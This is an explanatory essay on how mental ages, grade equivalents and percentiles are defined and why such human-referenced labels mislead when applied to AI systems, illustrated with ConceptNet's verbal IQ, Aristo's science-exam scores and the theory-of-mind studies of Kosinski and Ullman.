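# Grade level, mental age and "PhD-level": the validity of human-referenced scales for AI capability

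## How people are given mental ages, grade levels and percentiles

AI developers and researchers often describe a system by the kind of person whose performance it matches, such as a four-year-old, a "smart high-schooler" or a PhD. Scales that describe capability this way are human-referenced scales. They descend from tests that psychologists and educational publishers have made for children since the early twentieth century. The scores on those tests (mental ages, grade levels and percentiles) have exact definitions and well-known defects. These definitions and defects matter when a machine takes the test, because the scores depend on regularities in how people differ from one another. Most people find the same things hard, and someone who is good at one school task is usually good at others.

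### Mental age

The idea of mental age grew out of a 1904 measure that required the public schools of Paris to identify mentally defective children by individual examination. There was no agreed way to do this, so the psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon set out to develop one. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) wrote that the purpose was to measure a child's capacity "in order to know whether he is normal or retarded".

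In the last version of their scale, which dates from 1911, the examiner works through a list of short tasks, nearly always five for each age level (Binet and Simon, 1913, *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*). A three-year-old points to nose, eyes and mouth and repeats two digits. A six-year-old counts thirteen pennies and copies a lozenge, and a ten-year-old arranges five weights in order and criticises absurd statements. The child's mental age is the highest age for which he or she passes every task, plus one year for every five tasks passed at higher ages. A child who passes all the tasks for age eight, three for age nine and two for age ten therefore has a mental age of nine.

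In another of their worked examples, a child passes every task for age four, then one for age five, three for six, two for seven, four for eight, three for nine and two for ten. The fifteen extra passes add three years, giving a mental age of seven, even though the child fails four of the five tasks for five-year-olds and passes two of those for ten-year-olds.

Binet and Simon were open about how much of this was convention. On an ideal list, each child would pass every task up to a certain point and fail every task after it. They did not believe such a list existed, because an order that suited one child did not suit the next. Ten nine-year-olds failed 6 of their 50 attempts at the nine-year tasks and 14 of 50 at the ten-year tasks, and different children failed different ones. According to the manual, this was probably because memory, dexterity and other faculties develop unevenly and attention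 fluctuates. Binet and Simon therefore counted passes, but another way of counting would have produced "sensibly different results". They warned that talk of an eight-year-old with the intelligence of a seven-year-old could create illusions. They also noticed that children with the same mental age did not behave alike. Older children who lagged behind would sometimes list the objects in a picture, as very young children do, but their lists were much longer because they had had more years to learn words.

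A child's mental age depended on which children had supplied the norms. According to the manual's translator, Clara Harrison Town, the first standardisation used ten to fifteen children for each year of age. The norms of 1911 came from primary schools in the poorer districts of Paris. Children at a private school with classes of eight to ten pupils came out a year and a half ahead on average. Had that school supplied the norms, the same answers would have given other children in Paris mental ages about a year and a half lower.

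### Age equivalents, grade equivalents and percentiles

Modern publishers kept the idea and sampled more carefully. They give a test to a norm group, the people with whom later test-takers will be compared, and use the results to make a table that converts the number of items (single questions or tasks) a child gets right into a score that is easier to interpret. An age equivalent is the age at which a given number of correct items is the average or median, and a grade equivalent is the corresponding school grade. The digit after the decimal point in a grade equivalent counts months of the school year, so 7.2 means the second month of seventh grade. Central Rivers AEA (2017), an education agency in Iowa, explains that the median seventh-grader tested in spring receives 7.8 and the median eighth-grader 8.8.

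If a fourth-grader gets a grade equivalent of 7.2 in reading, the child did as well on the fourth-grade test as an older pupil would, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains with a similar example. Parents are likely to conclude that the child can do seventh-grade work, but the score doesn't show this because the test covered only fourth-grade material. Central Rivers AEA gives the example of a fourth-grader who scores 6.3 without having been taught or tested on any sixth-grade content. An older pupil has also spent the intervening years on material that the test leaves out. SUNY Cortland, discussing a sixth-grader with a grade equivalent of 9.3, concludes that the average ninth-grader probably still knows more.

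It is also quite possible that no seventh-grader took the test and that the 7.2 is an extrapolation. Cermak (1989), in *Norms and Scores*, explains that publishers seldom have the money to test every grade in every month. They test a few grades, fit a line through the results and use it to estimate the remaining values, including values beyond the grades they tested. Grade equivalents also mean different things in different subjects. In Cermak's hypothetical example, a third-grader's grade equivalent of 3.9 in one subject puts her ahead of 68 per cent of her peers, while her 3.6 in another puts her ahead of 74 per cent, because scores in the first subject are more spread out.

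Another defect of age equivalents is that their unit varies in size. Children learn words faster when they are small, so a year of age covers many items at the bottom of a vocabulary test and few at the top. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives figures for the PPVT-III, a test on which the child picks the picture that matches a spoken word. A raw score of 50 has an age equivalent of 4 years 0 months, and a score of 55 has one of 4 years 4 months. A score of 165 corresponds to 16 years 4 months, and 170 to 18 years 2 months. Five more words therefore add 4 months at age four and 22 months at sixteen. A lag of six months means about seven and a half raw points at age four but fewer than one and a half at sixteen, a difference that a lucky guess can make. Pearson therefore warns against adding, subtracting or averaging age equivalents. For some tests the publisher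 stops reporting them early, and on one scale of written expression they end at age 12.

A percentile rank is the percentage of the norm group who scored at or below a given score, so it compares a ten-year-old with other ten-year-olds instead of assigning a mental age. It needs few assumptions and is easy to explain, but its steps are unequal too. Cermak shows this on an intelligence test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 16. A 16-point rise from 100 lifts a child from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but the same rise from 132 lifts the child by less than two percentiles. Iowa Assessments' *Quick Reference Guide to Score Types* (2020) tells teachers not to average percentile ranks. When testers need to do arithmetic, they use standard scores, which give the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. Modern IQ is a standard score, no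 longer a ratio of mental age to actual age.

All of these scores are norm-referenced, meaning they compare one test-taker with others. Cermak stresses that they don't show whether a child has mastered a skill, and that a norm isn't a standard everyone should be brought up to, since about half of any group falls below its average. A criterion-referenced score records which tasks the test-taker passed, without comparing them with anyone else. For example, a Binet examiner's plus for "counts 13 pennies" and minus for "copies a lozenge" are criterion-referenced, but the mental age at the foot of the sheet is norm-referenced, and a reader can't tell from it which tasks the child passed.

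### Thurstone's objection to mental age

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that mental age is an inconsistent concept because testers were using two definitions that sound interchangeable but give different numbers. Under the customary definition, the mental age for a score is the age at which that score is average. Under the other, it is the average age of the people who make that score.

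He compared it to the card of heights and weights on a drugstore scale. A table of the average weight for each height cannot be read backwards to find the average height of people who weigh 180 pounds, because many shorter people who are heavy for their height also weigh 180 pounds. Statisticians describe the relationship in each direction with a separate regression line, and the two lines coincide only when the two quantities correlate perfectly, which age and test performance never do.

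The two definitions of mental age can give different results for the same score. Suppose a group of children has an average age of 8 with a standard deviation of 2 years, age and score correlate at 0.8, and average score rises linearly with age, as average age does with score. One child scores one standard deviation above the group's mean. If mental age means the age at which this score is average, the child's mental age is 10.5. Average scores rise by 0.8 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of age, so that age is 1/0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean age. If mental age means the average age of the children who make this score, it is 9.6, which is only 0.8 of a standard deviation above the mean age.

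Agreeing on a definition would settle this, but Thurstone's main complaint was that neither definition works for adults. Suppose average scores rise until 16 and then stay level. If mental age is the age at which a score is average, the average 16-year-old's score corresponds to every mental age from 16 up. A higher score is not the average at any age, so it has no mental age. Testers dealt with this by declaring the level reached at 16 or 18 to be "adult". Thurstone recalled with approval how the journalist Walter Lippmann had ridiculed the claim that American adults had an average mental age of 12 or 13. Lippmann argued that the army's tests of adults were as good a standard for adults as tests of a few hundred schoolchildren.

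Mental age can instead be defined as the average age of the people who make a given score. People of every adult age make the average adult score, so their mean age might be 35 or higher, depending almost entirely on how many 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds the tester chose to include. Thurstone thought the customary definition might be repaired by taking the lowest age at which the score is average, but that this one probably could not be. He advised dropping mental age and reporting percentiles or standard scores within an age group. These work for adults as well as children, and a teacher can still say that an eight-year-old does as well as the average ten-year-old.

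Binet and Simon cautioned in a footnote to their manual that the "adult" tasks mark only a level clearly above that of 15 years, because adults of different social classes differ so much that there are several adult levels. Labels for adult ability such as "graduate" and "expert" also group people by schooling and occupation rather than age.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Thurstone also proposed measuring performance on a scale made from the test items themselves. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, he took 3,000 London schoolchildren's results on Binet's questions and placed each question according to the share of an age group that passed it. For example, 39.1 per cent of seven-year-olds passed question 40, which puts it 0.28 standard deviations above their average ability, assuming ability follows a bell curve. Among eight-year-olds, 68.2 per cent passed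 it, which puts it 0.47 standard deviations below their average. Across all the questions, the difficulties calculated from neighbouring age groups correlated above 0.97 at every age from 3 to 14.

Binet and Simon never found an order of difficulty that held for every individual child, but the order was almost the same for groups of children of neighbouring ages. Both findings can be true if a question's difficulty determines only the chance that a child will pass it.

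The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch gave this idea its simplest form in 1960. In the Rasch model each person has an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty δ (delta), on the same scale, and the probability that the person passes the item is

P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

where e is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, on every item and at every point of the scale, so the unit has a fixed meaning that a year of mental age lacks. The model has another convenient property: once a person's total is known, the question of which items made it up adds nothing to the estimate of θ. Everyone with the same total on the same test gets the same ability.

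Suppose a person with θ = 0 takes five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives the probability of a correct answer on the easiest item as e²/(1 + e²) = 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. A machine has a very different record from this person's.

| Item difficulty (δ) | Person at θ = 0: chance of passing | Machine: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
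| 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Expected total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The person and the machine both have an expected score of 2.5 out of five. An examiner who looked only at average totals would put both at θ = 0. If that were the ability of the average ten-year-old, the examiner would report that the machine was at the level of a ten-year-old. But the machine always fails an item that the person passes 88 per cent of the time, and always passes one that the person gets right about one time in eight.

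Under the model, a person of any ability is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely to pass only the three easiest items as to pass only the three hardest. The machine passes only the three hardest half the time. If a schoolchild produced that answer sheet, a psychometrician would suspect copying or a faulty key. The label is also unreliable for predicting how the machine will do on other items. A person at θ = 0 has a 95 per cent chance of passing a still easier item, at δ = −3, but nothing in the machine's record supports the same expectation. The total is a fair summary of a test-taker only if the items have the difficulties for that test-taker that the model assigns to them. If their order of difficulty is different, an ability can still be calculated, but it doesn't describe the test-taker.

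### Validity and four conditions for a human label

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions someone draws from a score. This definition is shortened from the one in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies for education, psychology and measurement issue jointly (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement behind that wording and points out that it ties interpretation to use, so researchers have to judge a test for a specific purpose. For example, a vocabulary test may support conclusions about which ten-year-olds need help with reading, but not about which of them will make good interpreters.

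For a label that compares a machine with people, the cases above yield four conditions.

A score needs a relevant norm group. The private school in Paris shows how far a score can move when the comparison group changes. This problem is common in testing. Cermak mentions one test with norms from children in Tennessee and another with norms from Los Angeles, and advises caution in comparing results across them. When a machine is tested, whoever writes the label is free to choose the comparison group. "Better than most people" is a stronger claim when the people in the group do the task for a living than when most of them have never tried it.

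Applying such a scale to a machine requires that items rank from easiest to hardest in much the same order for the machine as for the people in the norm group. Thurstone's correlations are an example of the evidence to expect when this condition holds, and anyone with item-by-item results for a machine can run the same check. The five-item example shows that a total score cannot reveal a difference in order.

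The score must also predict other skills. Parents assume this when they take a score of 7.2 to mean that a child can do seventh-grade work, and for people the assumption is often reasonable. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this shared variation the general factor. Licensing exams rely on a correlation between exam results and later practice. The evidence in both cases comes from people, so it does not automatically apply to a machine that takes the same test.

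The last condition is that a unit must mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Anyone who describes progress as a climb from one age or grade to the next treats the steps as comparable, but the PPVT-III figures show that they can differ by a factor of more than five, even for children on a single test.

Few conclusions require all four conditions. Reporting that a system outscored 70 per cent of last year's candidates on an exam requires little more than naming the candidates. Predicting which questions it will get wrong requires a shared order of difficulty, and predicting how it will do in a job requires evidence that the score carries over to the job. Only claims about speed or distance depend on the unit. A label can therefore fail one condition and still be useful for a narrower purpose. The fourth-grader's 7.2 doesn't show whether the child can do seventh-grade work, but it is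 decent evidence that the child reads fourth-grade material very well and would benefit from something harder.

Binet's purpose was narrow in this way. Schools needed to know which children had fallen far behind, and the 1911 manual set the threshold at a lag of more than two years. A scale can serve that purpose without predicting careers or having equal steps throughout, but a two-year lag must be about as serious at six as at eleven. That is doubtful, and Pearson now advises against basing any diagnosis or school placement on age equivalents. A percentile among children of the same age is a better way to identify those who are far behind. The machine in the five-item example is a more extreme case, since its order of difficulty is the reverse of the human one. Someone who needs work like that in the two hardest items could still rely on the machine if they judge it by its record on those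 items and ignore the comparison with a ten-year-old.

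## Early systems scored as a four-year-old and as an eighth-grader

Researchers have compared machines with children and school students since the 1960s, long before a machine could take a test simply by reading it. The early studies describe in detail how researchers adapted each test, what they left out and how they arrived at an age or grade.

### ConceptNet and the four-year-old

ConceptNet 4 is a database of common-sense statements that a group at MIT collected from web users. Each entry links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn *IsA* deer". In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence (WPPSI-III), an IQ test for children aged four to seven. Most earlier programs had taken multiple-choice tests,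 but in the WPPSI-III a psychologist asks one child at a time open-ended questions. The team expected some of these questions to reveal what AI systems lacked. Because the publisher keeps the questions secret, the team developed its method on invented ones, such as "Why is it bad to put a knife in your mouth?", and then used the real ones under licence. All the example questions here are invented.

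The team could not put questions to ConceptNet as they would to a child, so they wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn each question into a query. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code identified a why-question and removed the opening words. ConceptNet's language tools reduced the rest to concepts, and pruning left "put sunscreen" and "summer". These went to AnalogySpace, a condensed version of the ConceptNet database. The full database is like a table with a row for each concept and a column for each thing that might be true of it, such as being part of a car. AnalogySpace approximates this table with a few hundred underlying dimensions (500 in this study), so it can score statements that nobody entered. Multiplying the table by the query produced a score for every possible answer. The code then discarded answers whose relation did not suit a why-question and returned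 the highest-scoring one left, which was that sunscreen is used for "box". The same procedure worked well for "Why do we have refrigerators in our kitchens?", where the answer was to store food.

Some of the code patched particular failures. For example, ConceptNet answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, so the team wrote a separate routine for colours. The score therefore reflects both ConceptNet and the added code, as the paper acknowledges.

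Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers according to the test manual. He did this twice, once counting only the top answer to each question (strict) and once taking the best of the top five (relaxed). The publisher's tables then convert the points on each subtest into a scaled score, for which the average among children of a given age is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. These are the results when ConceptNet counts as a child of exactly four:

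| Subtest | Invented example | Points (strict) | Scaled score (strict) | Scaled score (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both …? | 24 | 13 | 19 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 2 | 7 | 7 |

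The standard verbal IQ combines Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's strict scores on these were 10, 7 and 13. They total 30, the same as three average scores, which corresponds to an IQ of 100 in the tables. A high score for defining words offset a low score for working out what a set of clues refers to.

A child is scored against norms for the child's own age, but the team had to choose an age for ConceptNet. The same answers gave an IQ of 88 on the norms for five-year-olds and 72 on those for seven-year-olds. "Four" is thus an age equivalent. Even on the norms for four-year-olds, the result depended on the choice of subtests. The manual lets an examiner substitute Similarities or Comprehension for one of the three standard subtests. The best permitted selection put ConceptNet at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and the worst put it at the 21st.

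Ohlsson and colleagues state that ConceptNet has the verbal IQ of an average four-year-old but not a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They cite the large variation among subtests and "ordinary common sense". ConceptNet's wrong answers support them. One Word Reasoning question gave three clues: an animal with a mane if it is male, an animal that lives in Africa, and a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A child might well say "tiger", but would hardly say "farm" after hearing three times that the thing is an animal. One version of the query for "Why do people shake hands?" returned "epileptic fit".

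The test's construction adds to these doubts. Two points on Comprehension, the subtest closest to common sense, were enough for a scaled score of 7, only one standard deviation below the four-year-old average. Since four-year-olds earn few points there, the norms for that age make a near-total failure look like a mild weakness. The examiner also stops a subtest after a run of failures, such as five zeros in a row, which spares a child harder questions that he or she would almost certainly fail. The order of difficulty may differ for a machine, which might have answered some of the questions it never reached.

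The publicity left out much of this. The University of Illinois at Chicago announced the work in 2013 under the headline *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, although Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said in the release that scores this uneven might be a sign of something wrong in a child. Gizmodo objected to the headline. After the team presented its results, the university published them again as *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, with a caption about the poor score on why-questions. Each of the university's headlines fits part of the table above. The comparison appeared again in MIT Technology Review (2015), which reported that a machine had matched a four-year-old's score.

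### Evans's program and the high-school medians

People assigned grade levels to machines even earlier. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, a program for a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests, in which the solver picks which of five figures relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A.

In Evans's worked example, figure A shows a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it, and figure B shows the rectangle to the left of the triangle, with no dot. The program splits each figure into its parts and lists the relations among them, such as "inside" and "above". It then matches the parts of A with those of B and writes a rule for the change: remove the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one. Next it tries to apply the rule to figure C and each answer figure, dropping details that don't carry over, such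 as the outer shape being a triangle. If several rules survive, it chooses the answer figure whose rule keeps the most detail. In this case it chose the same figure as everyone Evans had asked.

Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test for which he had human scores. On tests of 30 such puzzles, median scores for college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth, and Evans estimated that his program could solve between 15 and 20. Half a century later, Ohlsson and colleagues described this estimate as a finding that the program had performed at about the level of ninth- to twelfth-graders.

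The wide range of grades reflects a narrow range of scores. The median rose by three puzzles over three years of high school, about one per grade, so an uncertainty of five puzzles in the estimate covers all of high school. Evans thought that improvements he had already planned would raise the program's score to perhaps 25. No grade had a median that high, so the scale would have had no label for the improved program.

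ANALOGY also had help that no student gets, because Evans typed in every figure by hand as a list of coordinates, line segments and arcs. He thought a simple program could do this step, and he may have been right. But some of the remaining work was also harder for ANALOGY than for a student. A person immediately sees two shapes when a triangle and a rectangle overlap, but ANALOGY could separate them only if one of the other figures showed them apart.

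### Aristo and the eighth-grade science exam

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence started the Aristo project in 2014 to answer grade-school science questions reliably, and tested the system on parts of real school exams. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that Aristo had correctly answered 91.6 per cent of a set of unseen eighth-grade questions, compared with 59.3 per cent for the best system of 2016. Without any adjustment, Aristo also scored over 83 per cent on questions from the twelfth-grade exam.

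Aristo combined eight question-answering methods. The simplest searched a collection of texts for a sentence that stated one of the answer options. Most of the improvement came from BERT and RoBERTa, early language models, which the team trained further on reading-comprehension and science questions. For each exam question, the system retrieved relevant sentences, gave them to the model with the question and one option at a time, and chose the option with the highest score.

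The 91.6 per cent score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Another quarter are multiple-choice questions with diagrams, and the remaining half ask pupils to write an answer. Clark and colleagues left out questions with diagrams because they were interested in language and reasoning. They left out written-answer questions because these often require explanation, and because only 38 of the 482 in 13 years of exams had no diagram.

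New York counts an overall score of 65 per cent as meeting the standards and one above 85 per cent as meeting them with distinction. Clark and colleagues suggest, as a loose comparison, that Aristo would earn the distinction if the same rule applied to the quarter of the exam it took. But the exam makes up about 60 per cent of the state's overall score, and laboratory work makes up the rest. If every exam question carries the same marks, a pupil who answered all of Aristo's questions correctly and did nothing else would score about 15 per cent overall, far below the 65 per cent needed to meet the standards.

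Aristo's results on the fourth-grade exam are a further reason to doubt the "eighth-grade" label. As a check, the team ran the system on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not part of its data. It averaged 92.8 per cent on the fourth-grade questions and 93.3 per cent on the eighth-grade ones. Four years of schooling separate the two exams for pupils, but Aristo scored about the same on both. The label describes the exam Aristo took, and the scores don't justify choosing eighth grade over fourth.

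The result was solid for this quarter of the exam. A version of the system given only the answer options got 38 per cent right across all the team's test sets, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so giveaway wording explains little of the score. When the team added four wrong options that had led Aristo to wrong answers to each question, and retrained it on the longer questions, scores fell by only about 10 per cent.

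Clark and colleagues tested Aristo on skills that a person who passes the exam would have, though they did not claim that it answered questions the way a person would. Without extra training, it scored 94 per cent on questions containing "not" and 98 per cent on questions that combined two properties, such as which of four people is big and blue. On simple counting it scored 6 per cent. In one counting question, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, and Aristo had to choose how many objects he is holding. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, but Aristo often chose "three", which was rarely correct. In Binet and Simon's scale, counting thirteen pennies is a task for six-year-olds.

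Clark and colleagues found that Aristo could answer counting questions almost perfectly after training on them, so this kind of system could learn the skill. But the 6 per cent score shows that success on the exam was not evidence of a skill that every eighth-grader has. Some of Aristo's mistakes on science questions were similar. Asked how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, it retrieved several sentences giving 27.3 days but chose 365 days instead of 30, apparently because nothing connected 27.3 with "about 30".

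### The dispute over IQ tests for machines

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests, starting with IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* He offered to have experts on intelligence assemble a special set of tests, but doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that a student project had already done something similar, and that its success was a reason not to use such tests.

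*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, which took a quarter of a semester's work and came with a list of 25,143 words. It handled a few common question formats, such as continuing the series 3, 6, 12, 24 or finding a prefix that completes several words, and its score included the expected result of random guessing on the rest. According to Ohlsson and colleagues, it scored at or slightly above the human average of 100 on nine of 12 tests from books and websites, though they add that it is unclear how carefully those tests were normed. Nobody thought the program was intelligent. A person's skill at number series usually carries over to other tasks, but this program could handle only the formats written into it.

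One response would be to choose questions that programs cannot yet answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines, and its designers have to replace it when the machines improve. It doesn't measure intelligence, since people can read distorted letters without thinking.

Their more fundamental objection is that machines are not a population. Question difficulties and IQ norms both come from samples of people, and no corresponding sample of machines exists, because a programmer can build almost anything, including a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Researchers also need a population to calculate which abilities correlate in machines. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as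 human intelligence?*, add that practice raises people's scores only to a limited extent, whereas a programmer can build a system solely for the test.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo prefer tests whose difficulty is defined mathematically. The difficulty of a number series, for example, could be the length of the shortest program that generates it, which is the same whoever takes the test. Hernández-Orallo had built a test of this kind in the 1990s, and people's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the 960-line program did slightly better on it than people did. Although each question had a mathematically defined difficulty, the test covered a narrow kind of task, and a special-purpose program could do well on it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore called for much broader "universal" tests, which they expected to take decades to develop.

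Ohlsson and colleagues defend a more modest use of IQ tests. They argue that a children's IQ test gives researchers an objective measure for evaluating AI systems and comparing them with one another, whether or not the systems resemble children. This is a good argument for individual subtests. ConceptNet's 20 points on Vocabulary and 2 on Comprehension can't be compared directly because the subtests differ in length and difficulty, but norms from children convert them to scaled scores of 13 and 7, which can be. From these the team learned that ConceptNet was weak at explaining why people do things. Besold and colleagues doubt that human tests are valid for machines, but they also consider them useful in research if researchers interpret the scores cautiously.

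Verbal IQ is a poorer measure because it can miss large changes in a system's performance. Between two releases of ConceptNet, which differed by about 5 per cent in the number of concepts, the strict Similarities score at age four fell from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations. The standard verbal IQ did not reflect this because Similarities isn't one of its three subtests. Comparisons between systems are also hard to keep fair, because a score can depend on the skill of whoever writes the queries as well as on the system. The team had planned to test Cyc, another large database of common-sense knowledge, but could not get it to answer more than a few of their practice questions. They attributed this to their own lack of training in Cyc and said that experts might have done better.

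Current language models need no such code because they take the questions in plain English, and they routinely answer ones like those about sunscreen and the Moon. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language model psychometrics* that the versatility earlier researchers had hoped for began to appear only with these models, but that the validity of human tests for machines is still disputed. A model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and the test questions may have been in its training data. Ohlsson and colleagues considered the secrecy of the Wechsler questions a significant disadvantage for research, but that secrecy now makes the questions somewhat less likely to appear in training data.

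## Language models on children's tests of theory of mind

Unlike the Wechsler questions, the standard test of a child's theory of mind is public. Psychologists have reprinted it and written variations since the 1980s, so it probably appears many times in the web text used to train language models. A widely reported claim that a language model performed like a nine-year-old was based on this test.

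### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, and so to explain and predict what they do. The usual test is a short story about someone who is mistaken. In the version that van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) used in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own basket. The child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the box, but a child who cannot set aside their own knowledge will say the basket.

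Children generally pass these tests from about the age of four. Psychologists treat a pass as a sign of a wider ability because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, decades of research have found that people who do well on such tests also tend to have good social and cognitive skills in a range of everyday settings. The age at which children pass depends on the method, however. The spoken version also requires language and attention. Some researchers have reported that infants pass simplified versions, which record where they look, at 15 months, but others dispute what those results mean.

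### Kosinski's scores and the ages attached to them

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from November 2022, had solved 93 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks. He compared this with the performance of nine-year-olds. TechRadar's headline was *ChatGPT is only 2 months old, but has a brain of a 9-year old*.

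Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis had written 40 new stories. Half were about an object that someone moves, like Sally's ball, and half were about a misleading container. In one of the container stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model had to continue sentences about the story, and Kosinski recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word. After "She believes that the bag is full of", davinci-003 gave "chocolate" 99 per cent. When Sam opened the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100 per cent. To solve a task, the model had to complete three such sentences correctly, and three more about the same story with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Kosinski also shuffled the words of one story of each type 10,000 times. The model was then right for only about 3 per cent of the shuffled versions of the popcorn story and 11 per cent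 of those of the moved-object story, so it was not simply counting words.

But the character was mistaken in every story. A model that always assumed so would have passed. In later versions Kosinski added three controls to each story in which the character knows the truth, for example because he watches the move or hears about it by telephone. With the mirror images, a task now consisted of eight stories and 16 questions, and one wrong answer meant failure. The scores and ages changed as follows between the first preprint, Kosinski's March revision, his August revision, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and the journal article, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024):

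| Version | Stories per task | davinci-003 | Child's age | GPT-4 | Child's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 | 93% | nine | not tested | – |
| March 2023 | 2 | 90% | seven | 95% | none given |
| August 2023 | 8 | 35% | three | 90% | seven |
| Journal, 2024 | 8 | 20% | below three | 75% | six |

Davinci-003's score fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Kosinski attributes 30 points of the drop to rewriting the stories as reviewers had recommended, and the other 40 to the controls. GPT-4's score fell much less.

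The ages also changed because the norm group changed, as with the private school in Paris. An older model, davinci-002, solved 70 per cent of the tasks in both February and March, but its age equivalent was seven in the first version and six in the second. The February ages came from a single 2012 study of children, whereas the final ones came from a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

Even the final comparison uses two different percentages. The children's figure is their average performance on false-belief tasks, while the model's is the share of tasks on which it got all 16 answers right. Someone guessing between two places would answer half the questions correctly but solve only one 16-question task in 65,536. Kosinski also cites research showing that four- to six-year-olds make mistakes when a character's belief is true. An age of six may therefore be too low for GPT-4, but nobody can tell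 by how much without giving children the full set.

### Ullman's altered stories

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the first preprint within the month. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories, the one about the popcorn and one in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, and made small changes to what the characters could see or know. In each of his eight variants, davinci-003 strongly preferred a wrong answer:

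| Change to the story | Wrong belief the model attributed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John: old place | 94% |
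| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John: old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John: old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark: old place | 99% |

The answers also depended on details of the prompt that should make no difference. When Ullman tested the transparent bag story indirectly, by having the model complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, the more likely completion was "popcorn". He had first reported "chocolate" for this prompt too, and traced the discrepancy to an extra space before one of the sentences.

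Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has mastered 99 per cent of multiplication, because it has probably memorised the answers.

Kosinski objects that eight examples built from two stories do not show how often a model fails. Failure on a variant also does not prove that the ability is absent, since it can have other causes. People also fail altered or unfamiliar items. Poor children have failed an intelligence test question because they did not know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may similarly not have understood transparency. Ullman concedes that, in the example of the cat on the basket, the model may have misunderstood the scene or the word "on".

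Kosinski is right that eight examples do not establish a rate, but the results of his own controls do, and they support Ullman's view of davinci-003. The model's score fell from 60 to 20 per cent once it also had to recognise when a character was not mistaken. Kosinski's point about other causes is a good reason to think the model might still have some theory of mind. It does little to support the comparison with a nine-year-old, because a child of that age knows what a transparent bag is. Someone who hears that a system performs like a nine-year-old will expect it to manage Ullman's stories, whichever skills they require.

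### Models and children on the same questions

Kosinski took the children's scores from the literature, but Van Duijn and colleagues gave the same tests to 11 models and to 73 children aged seven to ten. Besides the story about the ball, they used a second-order version about what Sally thinks Anne believes, a set of stories about lies, sarcasm and bluffs, and an unpublished test with statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew" where the shop was. Across the tests, most models scored below the children, but some of the larger models trained to follow instructions scored above them, and GPT-4 did best by a wide margin.

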